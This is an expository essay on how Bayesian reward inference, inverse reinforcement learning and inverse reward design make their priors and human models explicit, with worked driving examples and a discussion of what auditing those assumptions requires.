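# Explicit priors over human preferences and the auditing of alignment assumptions

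## Rewards, priors and human models, and what an audit needs

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act on what people want. One family of methods treats this as statistical inference. The system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and revises its estimate as it observes what the person does, says or chooses. The designer has to supply a prior and a human model in advance. The prior gives a probability to each thing the person may want before any evidence comes in. The human model gives the probability of each action or answer for a person with given wants.

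Bayesian reward inference uses a prior over rewards and a model of human behaviour to infer what a person wants from what they do. Inverse reward design treats the goal a designer wrote down as evidence about the goal the designer intended. An assistance game is a cooperative game between a person and a machine in which only the person knows the goal. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) see the Bayesian approach as a way to implement three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is at first uncertain what these are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

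A prior and a human model are claims about people that can be wrong. In an audit, someone other than the builder examines an assumption and can find out whether it holds and what follows if it doesn't. Whether anyone can audit these assumptions depends a good deal on the form they take, so the mathematics comes first.

### Inferring what a taxi driver wants

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to work out what taxi drivers cared about from the routes they took. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. The study is an everyday example that illustrates most of the terms used here.

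The environment determines what a person can do and what happens next. Here it was a map of more than 300,000 road segments, with about 900,000 possible moves between them. Features are the properties of an outcome that the method takes into account. Each route had 22, including the miles on interstates, the miles on local roads and the number of sharp left turns. The reward function gives every route a number that represents how much the driver wants it. In this study, that number is the sum of the route's features, each multiplied by a weight. A policy is a rule for acting, such as "at this junction, on the way to the airport, turn left", and it may give probabilities instead of a single move.

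Someone gives route-planning software a reward function that defines what makes a route good, and the software finds a policy that produces a good route. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring the reward function's weights from observed driving.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

Write θ for a candidate reward function (for the taxi drivers, one setting of the 22 weights) and D for the observed behaviour. Then

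P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior. P(D | θ) is the human model, which gives the probability that a person with reward function θ would have behaved as observed. Multiplying the two for every candidate θ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, P(θ | D), which is the probability of each candidate given the evidence.

Assumptions enter this formula at four places. The first is the hypothesis space, the set of candidate reward functions that someone chooses to consider. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a reward function missing from that set. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other costs, but none of their model's 22 weights can represent a preference for a good view. The prior then spreads probability over the hypothesis space, and the human model links what people want to what they do.

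The environment is easier to overlook because the formula has no symbol for it, yet the probability of an action depends on where the action leads and what else the person could have done. Bajgar and colleagues state the usual assumption that everything about the environment is known except the reward function and possibly how actions change the world. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that when a person demonstrates a task to a robot, nobody shows the robot the alternatives the person passed over. The designer assumes what they were, and a wrong assumption may make the inferred reward worse.

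### Boltzmann rationality

For the human model the field has settled, more or less, on one formula. In the version that Jeon and colleagues give, simplified a little, a person with reward function θ picks option c with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option under θ and the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. This is Boltzmann rationality. People choose better options exponentially more often, but they do not always choose the best one. The rationality parameter, β, governs how reliable they are. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, β at zero means choice at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best option. With exactly two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers. *Mitigating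 Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard assumption in that kind of training, with β usually held fixed.

There are reasons to use the formula beyond convenience. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the maximum-entropy description, meaning the least committal one, of a person who on average settles for an option within some margin of the best. Other descriptions are about as plausible, though. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which chance perturbs the value of each option and the person picks the one with the highest resulting value. The formula also requires the designer to choose β, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines what that value should be.

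Two designers who both use a Boltzmann model with the same β can still be assuming different behavior. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A driver who chooses among whole routes takes each with probability one third, while a driver who chooses one turn at a time takes the separate route with probability one half and each of the other two with probability one quarter. An observer who expects turn-by-turn choice will therefore interpret the same trips differently from one who expects whole-route choice.

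### One choice, three conclusions

A driver can take one of two roads home, A (the motorway) or B (the quiet road). The hypothesis space has two members, "wants A" and "wants B". Under "wants A", road A is worth 1 and road B is worth 0. Under "wants B", the values are reversed. The driver takes A.

With β = 2, a driver who wants A takes A with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a driver who wants B takes A with probability 0.12. If the prior is even, the posterior for "wants A" after seeing the driver take A is therefore 0.88. If the designer thinks people are less reliable and sets β to 0.5, the choice of A is weaker evidence, and the posterior drops to 0.62. If the designer keeps β at 2 but believes that few people like motorways, with a prior of 0.1 for "wants A", the posterior is (0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12), or about 0.45.

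The driver did the same thing each time, so the difference comes entirely from what the designer wrote down beforehand. That difference can change what the machine does next. If the machine chooses tomorrow's road to maximize expected reward, it takes A at 0.88 and at 0.62, but at 0.45 it takes B, the road the driver has just turned down.

These variations change only the prior and the human model, but the hypothesis space has a similar effect. If we add a third candidate, "does not care", under which both roads are worth the same, give all three candidates equal prior probability and keep β at 2, the posterior for "wants A" is 0.59. Assumptions about the environment also matter. Suppose a crew had closed road B that morning and the machine's map did not show it. The driver had no choice, so the trip is not evidence of what the driver wants and the posterior should stay at 0.5, but the machine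 still computes 0.88.

### Where the methods came from

Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, but Kalman had studied essentially the same problem in control theory in 1964, under the name inverse optimal control. Bajgar and colleagues remark that the two research communities have stayed somewhat separate. Economics and psychology have a related idea, revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of them.

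In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) supplied working algorithms but encountered a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions fits the same observed policy. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes nothing better than anything else. Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose among these functions, picking one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

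Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidate reward functions and gave each a probability instead of breaking the tie. They also proved that when the observed behaviour is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns exactly the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and so treats most situations as hardly mattering to the person. The earlier method therefore already contained the equivalent of a prior, though Ng and Russell did not call it one.

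The taxi study followed a year later. Many distributions of drivers over routes reproduce the same average features, so Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose the one that adds no preferences beyond what the data require. The exponential formula follows from that principle. Engineers have since applied inverse reinforcement learning to navigation in Google Maps and to self-driving vehicles in real traffic, but Bajgar and colleagues observe that work at that scale has generally used a single estimate of the reward function instead of keeping the posterior.

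### The case for writing assumptions down

People who favour explicit assumptions usually begin by saying that everybody makes assumptions anyway. In the lecture *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008), who builds social simulations, answers sceptics who ask whether a modeller can validate the model. Epstein replies that anyone who imagines how an epidemic will spread is also running a model, but one with hidden assumptions, untested consistency and unknown consequences, and asks, "Can you validate yours?" A written model at least lets other people replicate the results, change an assumption and see what difference it makes.

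*Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* applies the same argument to priors, which critics see as the weak point of Bayesian statistics. Defenders answer that an honest Bayesian analysis has to state its assumptions, whereas analysts who call their method "objective" make theirs hard for a reader to recognise. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, would drop the words "subjective" and "objective" and ask for a "paper trail" from outside information, through the modelling choices, to the conclusion.

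The argument has some force in AI alignment, because methods without a stated prior also depend on beliefs about people. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) distinguish the explicit premises behind training language models on human judgements from the implicit ones, which they call presumptions. They also complain that developers have seldom released the learned reward functions or evaluated them rigorously. Testing a finished system does not avoid the problem. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that any such test rests on fairly strong assumptions of its own, such as that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use.

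A driver who dislikes the prior of 0.1 in the example can object to it and propose another number. If a system is wrong about the same driver because of who happened to label its training data, the driver has no stated assumption to dispute. Explicit methods therefore seem to have a real advantage, though stating an assumption only lets people start a dispute about it.

### Five conditions for an audit

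Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards laid down in advance. They distinguish auditability from transparency, which is only the availability of information. For a single assumption, such as the prior of 0.1 for "wants A", auditability comes down to five conditions:

1. The builder has written it down. The figure 0.1 stands in the documentation.
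2. A reader can tell what it implies. Before it has watched anyone drive, the machine treats nine drivers in ten as wanting the quiet road.
3. Data could show it false. A good survey in which half the drivers prefer the motorway would count heavily against it.
4. An examiner can trace its effect on the system's conduct. With β = 2, any prior below about 0.12 sends the machine down B after it has seen the driver take A.
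5. Someone independent can examine it and get a hearing. A researcher outside the company can rerun the calculation and publish the result, and the company has to answer.

All five conditions can be met in the toy example, but in real systems meeting the first does not guarantee the other four. Each method therefore needs to be examined for how far those four hold.

A prior can be explicit and still give a reader very little information. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers the reward function behind a language model's outputs. Its stated prior is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, which expresses an initial belief that no feature is more important than any other. But the features are unlabelled coordinates in a neural network's internal representation of text, so a reader can check the formula without knowing which kinds of sentence the prior favours.

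Some written assumptions can be tested against data. Ziebart and colleagues compared their whole-route model of drivers with the turn-by-turn model on 7,403 trips held out of the training data. The most likely path under the whole-route model matched 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 77.3 percent for the turn-by-turn model, a small but statistically significant difference. Trip data seem less able to test the claim that drivers who speed do so by mistake, because the claim that they enjoy speed predicts the same trips.

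With two hypotheses and one choice, the tipping point of 0.12 can be found with a pocket calculator, but tracing a prior's effects quickly takes more computation as models grow more complex. In *Some discussions on the Read Paper*, a reply to Gelman and Hennig, Celeux (2017) doubts that Bayesian methods provide transparency so easily in complex models, and writes that choosing priors can look like "a sorcerer's apprentice game". In Celeux's view, the influence of the prior's settings can be hard to analyse, and measuring it requires thorough sensitivity analyses, which take a lot of computation because the inference must be rerun under many different assumptions.

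The condition about independence concerns institutions more than mathematics. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust in the leading AI companies, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want outside auditors who have deep access to non-public information and are free of commercial or political influence. Present arrangements fall short of this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that AI firms are reluctant to grant access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers decide who gets access and on what terms, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits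 of AI built into larger systems and found that most had no external, independent auditor.

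## What the prior does in Bayesian reward inference

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the clearest setting in which to examine a prior, because the prior is a separate factor that anyone can replace. How much replacing it matters depends on the data. For some questions about a person, a few observations make the prior irrelevant, but for others it still matters however many observations there are.

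### From a prior to a policy

Ramachandran and Amir model the world as a set of states, such as the junctions on a map, connected by actions. The reward function here gives a number to each state instead of each route. The designer first chooses a prior over such functions, and the machine computes action values for each candidate function. The value of an action, Q*(s, a), is the reward the person collects in state s plus the rewards they can expect later if they act as well as possible, with later rewards discounted slightly. For example, a driver may turn into an ugly side street because it leads to the ring road, and the value of that turn includes the reward for reaching the ring road.

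Next the machine scores the demonstrations with the human model. If O is the list of observed states and actions, the posterior is

P(R | O) ∝ exp(β Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) · P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir write α for the rationality parameter β and describe it as confidence in the person's ability to choose well. They assume that the person is not exploring, follows one fixed rule throughout, and makes each choice independently given the reward function. Their model therefore treats a driver who takes the same road thirty times out of habit as having made thirty independent choices.

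The full Boltzmann formula also has a denominator, a sum over all the available actions, which changes with the reward function. Bajgar and colleagues keep it, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant and drop it when they prove that their sampler converges quickly. Adding one unit to the reward of every state has no effect when the denominator is kept. When it is dropped, the addition raises the score of any demonstrations, so the posterior leans towards reward functions that are high everywhere. Nobody chose this as a belief about people, but a reader can find it because the formula is written out.

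The posterior has no convenient closed form, so the machine samples from it. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward function, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects it depending on how the new function's posterior probability compares with the old one's. The average of many samples estimates the posterior mean reward function.

The last step is to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning for the mean reward function minimises the expected loss over the whole posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. This simplifies planning, but it also means that two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same behaviour, however different their spread. A machine that is sure a person is indifferent between two roads will act the same as one that has no idea which road the person prefers, unless the designer adds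 a rule that accounts for uncertainty.

### What the usual priors claim about people

By default, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent. They let the designer choose the shape of the prior distribution, and each shape amounts to a claim about what people are like.

| Prior on rewards | Claim about the person | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −Rmax and Rmax | Strong likes and dislikes are as common as indifference | No information about the problem |
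| Gaussian, centred on zero | Most states matter little, and extreme rewards are very rare | Problems where few states matter |
| Laplacian, centred on zero | Most states hardly matter, but a few may matter a lot | The same |
| Beta, with peaks at both ends | A state is either a goal or close to worthless | Planning towards a goal |
| Ising, which links neighbouring states | Similar situations have related rewards | Adventure games |

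Assuming that rewards are independent across states is also a strong claim. It implies that a driver's hatred of one motorway junction has no bearing on how they feel about the next. The Ising prior, which Ramachandran and Amir borrow from the physics of magnets, drops this assumption. It assigns a reward function R a probability proportional to exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)), where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs of states. With the signs as printed, neighbours tend to agree if J is negative and differ if J is positive. An auditor therefore needs to know a prior's parameter values as well as its family.

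Ramachandran and Amir's two sets of experiments give different impressions of how much the choice of prior matters in practice. In the first, they generated random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, drew the rewards from a Gaussian, and ran the inference with a uniform prior. Although this prior was wrong, the method still came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's older algorithm, and its policies had lower loss. In the second, they generated small adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards. The Ising prior recovered the rewards in these games significantly better than either the uniform or the Gaussian prior.

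### When the data overrule the prior

In the example of the driver with two roads home, a prior of 0.1 for "wants A" led to a posterior near 0.5 after one trip along A. With β = 2, each further trip along A multiplies the odds of "wants A" by e², or about 7.4. After three trips, a prior of 0.1 leads to a posterior of 0.98, and a prior of 0.5 leads to 0.998. After five trips, even a prior of 0.001 leads to a posterior of 0.96. Such a prior hardly seems worth disputing if the machine will watch the driver for a month.

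The model of human choice determines how quickly observations outweigh the prior. With β at 0.5, it takes twelve trips to provide as much evidence as three would at a higher β. If the trips are really one habit repeated, treating them as independent choices makes the posterior narrow much faster than it should.

A prior of exactly zero is an exception, because multiplying it by any likelihood leaves it at zero. A less obvious exception occurs when two candidate reward functions always give behaviour the same probabilities. Bayes' rule shifts probability between candidates only when they give the observed behaviour different probabilities, so the relative odds of these two stay where the designer put them. Such pairs are common. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the degeneracy Ng and Russell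 found, in which many reward functions fit one policy, persists under each of the three usual human models. Theorems on reward ambiguity describe this degeneracy in general, but a small example is enough to show how the prior affects it.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose that in one city all the riverside roads have new surfaces and no other roads do. A machine watches people drive there and assumes that a road is worth w₁ if it runs along the river, plus w₂ if its surface is new. The designer gives the two weights independent N(0,1) priors, which are bell curves centred on zero with variance 1.

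Since every road has both features or neither, the weights affect behaviour only through their sum. Write s for w₁ + w₂ and d for w₁ − w₂. Under the prior each has mean 0 and variance 2, and because the two weights have equal variances, s and d are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

P(s, d | data) ∝ P(data | s) · P(s) · P(d)

The last factor does not depend on the data. If each observation were a direct reading of s with noise of variance 1, then n observations would shrink the variance of s to 2/(1 + 2n), which is about 0.01 after a hundred observations. The variance of d would remain 2 for any n. Replacing the noisy readings with a Boltzmann model changes how quickly uncertainty about s shrinks, but does not reduce uncertainty about d.

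Suppose the data show that s is 2. Each weight then has a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 1/2. This uncertainty does no harm in the first city, because the machine values every road there correctly. But suppose the machine is then used in a city where the riverside road is full of potholes and the inland road is new. The choice between them depends only on d, which the machine estimates to be zero, so it has to break a tie and will be wrong half the time. Its expected loss, compared with a machine that knew d, is about 0.56, more than a quarter of what a road with both features is worth to the driver. More trips from the first city cannot reduce this loss.

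A small change in the prior breaks the tie. If the designer thinks that people differ more about views than about road surfaces and gives w₁ a variance of 4, the same data yield estimates of 1.6 for the river and 0.4 for the surface, and the machine takes the riverside road. If the designer gives w₂ the larger variance instead, the machine takes the inland road. The data now change the estimate of d, but only because d and s are correlated in the prior. For any given s, the designer's prior alone determines the distribution of d.

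The shape of the prior also matters. With s at 2, a Gaussian prior makes an even split between the weights most likely. A Laplacian prior makes every split from (2, 0) to (0, 2) equally likely. A Beta prior with Rmax at 2 puts nearly all the probability on the two extremes, where one feature has all the value. A machine that plans on the mean gets the same tie in all three cases, but one that guards against bad outcomes faces much more risk under the Beta prior.

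### A wrong prior that did wash out

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, October 2026) reports an experiment that seems to point the other way. A simulated gambler plays 2,000 rounds on four slot machines, whose average payoffs are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and learns along the way which pays best. An observer sees which machine the gambler picks, but not the payoffs, and tries to infer how far apart the gambler currently believes the machines' average payoffs to be. To do this, the observer needs to know how uncertain the gambler was at the start, which the simulation sets at a variance of 1 for each machine.

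Petriconi and colleagues then gave the observer the wrong variance for one machine, set at a quarter, half, twice or four times the true value, and averaged the results over 100 runs. To isolate the effect, they let the observer see the gambler's exact choice probabilities. The errors were largest in the early rounds and generally shrank after that. They were most pronounced when the wrong variance belonged to the best machine, which is part of every comparison.

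If payoff noise has variance 1, a starting variance of v for a machine becomes 1/(1/v + n) after n plays of that machine. Suppose the true v is 1 and the observer assumes 4. After ten plays, the variance is 0.091 with the true value and 0.098 with the assumed one, and after a hundred plays the two differ by less than one percent. In the example of the two cities, the count for d stays at zero, as it would for a slot machine that the gambler never played.

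The experiment also measures error only in rounds where the gambler still has a fair chance of picking either the favourite or the alternative. Once the gambler settles on a favourite, very different beliefs about the other machines lead to almost the same behaviour, and Petriconi and colleagues do not try to recover beliefs from those rounds. The falling error curve therefore covers only the part of the problem where behaviour is informative. The experiment also concerns an assumption about how the gambler learns, which is part of the human model and not the prior over what people want. The result is reassuring about wrong numbers that later data can correct, but later data cannot correct the difference d in the two-city example.

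### Why a flat prior is not neutral

The prior decides what the data cannot, and even a flat prior is informative, because it is flat only with respect to some way of writing the preference down. Suppose two designers know only that the most extra time a driver will spend to save one euro is between 1 and 10 minutes, and both want to express ignorance about where in that range it lies. One puts a flat prior on the number of minutes, which gives a 56 percent chance that the driver would spend more than five minutes. The other writes the same preference as euros per minute, between 0.1 and 1, and puts a flat prior on that, which gives an 11 percent chance.

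Lazzati and Metelli show a similar problem in the flat prior that Ramachandran and Amir proposed, applied to rewards between −1 and 1. Their proof uses an environment with two states, which we can picture as a home and a town. A person at home can stay there or move to the town permanently, and the town offers two activities. A plan consists of a choice to stay or leave and a choice of activity for whenever the person is in town, so there are four plans. A prior that treated the plans equally would make each one best with probability 1/4. For a person who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, the flat prior gives "stay, and prefer the first activity in town" a probability of only 1/6, because that plan is best only if home is worth more than the first activity and the first more than the second, which is one of six equally likely orderings.

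By the same count, the prior probability that the person wants to leave home is 2/3, because the list has two entries for the town and one for home. A third town activity would raise it to 3/4. Whoever decides how finely to describe the town therefore also sets the machine's prior over what people want, probably without noticing.

Lazzati and Metelli find that the flat prior is fair in the sense that it treats every plan alike when averaged over all possible environments, at least for a person who always acts optimally. But a machine works in one environment at a time, and for Boltzmann-type human models the prior doesn't treat every plan alike even on average.

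Their remedy is a prior tailored to the environment and the human model. It limits the values that a reward function gives rise to, instead of the rewards themselves, and makes every plan equally likely in that environment, but not necessarily in others. Their Proposition D.5 shows this with two environments that have the same states and actions. In the first, a person has two actions that both leave them where they are, and the prior treats the two alike. In the second, one of the actions moves the person elsewhere permanently, and the same prior no longer treats staying and leaving alike. If an action can be at most 1 worse than the best one, the prior gives staying a probability of about 40 percent and leaving about 60 percent. This matters because the main reason to infer rewards is to use them in a new environment. A machine that stayed where the demonstrations took place could copy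 them instead.

The new prior also affects what the machine infers a person wants. For a person who acts optimally, the average reward function under this prior gives 1 to the action the person took in each state they visited and 0 to every other action there. Lazzati and Metelli tried this out in a ten-by-ten grid, then reversed the controls so that "left" moved right. The machine tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the states where it had seen them. A person who had pressed "right" to get to the right-hand side of the grid would not want that. The demonstrations fit both a preference for those actions and a preference for reaching the right-hand side, so the result depended on the prior, which was chosen for its fairness. Lazzati and Metelli say they use the prior only as a mathematical tool and do not assume that people's rewards follow it, so an auditor has no claim about people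 to test against a survey.

A machine can do without a prior by planning for the worst reward function that fits the data. But unless someone bounds the set of reward functions, the worst case can be infinitely bad for every policy, and Lazzati and Metelli note that nobody knows what bias a particular choice of bounds introduces. A designer who replaces the prior with bounds therefore still has to justify the bounds.

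### How far the method scales, and what the approximation adds

PolicyWalk has to find the best policy for each reward function it considers, or at least update the previous policy, which becomes too slow in large problems. QVIRL, a method from Bajgar and colleagues, reverses the order of the calculation. It uses a neural network to represent a probability distribution over action values, then computes the rewards in one step, since the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. QVIRL uses variational inference, which means it fits the closest distribution it can find within a convenient family, here the Gaussians, instead of sampling from the true posterior.

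This made it the first Bayesian method for the problem to learn from raw screen images. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on 20 demonstrations from each of two Atari games. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that keeps only a single estimate. The demonstrator was a trained program built to follow the Boltzmann model, so the result shows that the computation is feasible at this size but not how well the inference would work on people.

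An approximate posterior also needs auditing, because it can be wrong even when the prior and the human model are right. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids of 64 squares each. A correct method's 90 percent intervals should contain the true reward about 90 percent of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90.1 percent of the time, a slow reference sampler's 88.8 percent, and those of AVRIL, an earlier variational method, 52.1 percent. A user of AVRIL could have checked every written assumption and still received a badly overconfident answer. The true rewards in these grids came from a Gaussian, the same family as the prior, so the test evaluates the approximation, not whether the prior suits anyone. The Atari games have no reference sampler for comparison.

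In small problems, QVIRL uses Bayes' rule to determine how much weight the prior gets relative to the data. In continuous ones, Bajgar and colleagues have to set that weight by hand through a parameter λ, which they describe as unfortunate. An auditor then needs to know λ as well as the prior to tell how strong the prior is. The network also learns its posterior only where it has training data. Elsewhere, an exact posterior would fall back on what the prior implies, but the network extrapolates instead. Bajgar and colleagues recommend also training on states the demonstrator never visited, which pulls the posterior there back towards the prior. Without that step, the learned posterior may not reflect the written prior in those states, where the prior matters most.

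### Where an audit should look

Each grid came with five demonstrations of five steps, so the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. The reference sampler had the correct human model and a nearly exact posterior, yet its policy scored only 75.4 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. Much of the shortfall probably comes from squares where the machine had little information besides the prior.

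An auditor with limited time should therefore start from the decisions the machine will face. The difference in reward between two options is a combination of weights, and the auditor can divide the variance of that combination after the data by its variance before. In the two-city example, after a hundred readings, this ratio is 0.005 for the sum and 1 for the difference. If the ratio is near zero, the prior has little effect on the estimate, but if it is well above zero, the machine will be acting largely on the designer's prior. When rewards are weighted sums of features, part of this work needs no behavioural data, since a list of the roads in both cities is enough to show that river and surface coincide in one and separate in the other. A feature that never occurs in training, such as the lava in the test world of inverse reward design, is the extreme case.

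Once the auditor has found such a combination, prior predictive checks, which simulate people from the prior, can show whether the prior's implications are believable. The builder can also collect better data. Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL's uncertainty to choose where the next demonstration should start, and in a simulated moon-landing task this worked substantially better than choosing at random. But a new starting point helps only if the environment contains a place where the candidates disagree, and the first city has no such road. There the builder has to ask drivers whether they care about the river or the surface, or watch them in the second city. By contrast, three more trips will settle whether the prior for "wants A" should be 0.1 or 0.5.

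## Inverse reward design: reading a written reward as evidence

Instead of watching drivers, a builder could write down what each kind of road is worth, but people who write reward functions forget things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward function as one more observation about what its author wants. Interpreting it requires a human model, just as interpreting a driver's choice of road does.

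In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot behaves well. Later it meets lava, which she never considered. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in. A robot that knows which maps Alice used can do better. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so she may well have intended that one.

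Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation. If someone tells us that some of the apples are red, we usually assume that not all of them are, because the speaker could just as easily have said "all". Similarly, we have to interpret Alice's numbers in light of the other numbers she could have written and the maps on which she tried them.

### From a proxy to a posterior

As in the taxi study, the reward of a route ξ is w·φ(ξ), a weighted sum of its features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The weights w* reflect what Alice wants, and the weights w̃ are the ones she writes down (the proxy reward). The training environment M̃ is the set of maps she had in mind.

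The model begins with what Alice expects the robot to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow the whole-route model that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers, and assume she expects the robot to take route ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). Averaging the features over those routes gives φ̃, a summary of how the robot behaves in M̃ when it follows the proxy. Because rewards are linear in the features, the true value of that behaviour to Alice is w*·φ̃. She tends to choose proxies for which this value is high:

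P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

This is Boltzmann rationality with reward functions as the options, and β says how good Alice is at picking one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for any candidate w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)] · P(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(w′)) dw′

The integral runs over every proxy w′ Alice could have written, and φ̃(w′) is the average behaviour w′ would have produced on her maps.

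Alice's weights affect the posterior only through φ̃, the behaviour they lead to in training. If she deliberately gave lava a weight of −10 but none of her test maps contained any, the posterior would be the same as if she had written +1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this, since they want reward functions with similar training behaviour to count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. That seems right for a weight Alice never thought about, but when she chose the weight as a warning, it discards the best available evidence about lava.

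### The constant that makes it hard

The constant Z̃(w) differs between candidates, so we can't ignore it when comparing them. It ensures that a candidate gains probability only if Alice's proxy did well under that candidate compared with the other proxies she might have chosen. Without it, the posterior would favour rewards that are high everywhere, as it did without the denominator in Ramachandran and Amir's formula.

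To calculate Z̃(w) exactly, the robot would have to work out how it would behave under each of infinitely many possible proxies, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Statisticians call a likelihood of this kind doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways of approximating Z̃(w). One is to draw a finite sample of proxies, solve the planning problem for each and add up the results. They found that including the candidate w in the sum helped.

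The other is to replace the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, raised to the power β. The posterior then becomes

P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

The expression in brackets is what the taxi model would give for a single demonstration with features φ̃. So the robot solves the training maps using Alice's proxy, treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations from her, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. This makes β much easier to argue about. Someone who sets it to 50 is claiming that Alice's one set of numbers provides as much evidence as 50 independent demonstrations by her. That can overcount the evidence, as with the driver's thirty habitual trips.

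P(w) has also disappeared from this version. Leaving it out amounts to a flat prior over whatever range of weights the program considers.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that used each of the two approximations and then planned cautiously. For each robot, they measured the share of runs in which it touched a lava cell.

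In two versions of the test, the robot had direct readings of the terrain. One version gave it a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, which never appeared in training. The other gave it two sensors that always agreed in training, so the training data could not separate them, just as trips in the first city could not separate river views from new road surfaces. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other.

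The other two versions hid the terrain from the robot. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell curve that depended on the terrain, and none was a lava indicator. The simulated designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, the designer turned these values into a proxy by fitting a linear formula to 1,000 sample cells of the three familiar terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and put the weights on the labels.

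The paper presents the results as a bar chart with no printed values. With direct terrain readings, the cautious robots touched lava less often than the literal one, both when lava was new and when a sensor misread it. With the 50 raw numbers, the pattern was essentially the same, though the chart's axis runs to 0.8 instead of 0.4. The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier with three labels must give lava one of them, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target, which attracts a literal robot. The inference was also harder because the robot had to explain behaviour that depended on the labels, using a reward function that was linear in the raw numbers, while also recovering the right uncertainty about lava.

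No person designed a reward function in any of these experiments. In the two versions with direct readings, the experimenters drew the proxy reward at random. In the published peer reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one reviewer called the test worlds suitable as a proof of concept but asked to see a real problem with a reward obtained from a human.

### Where the caution comes from

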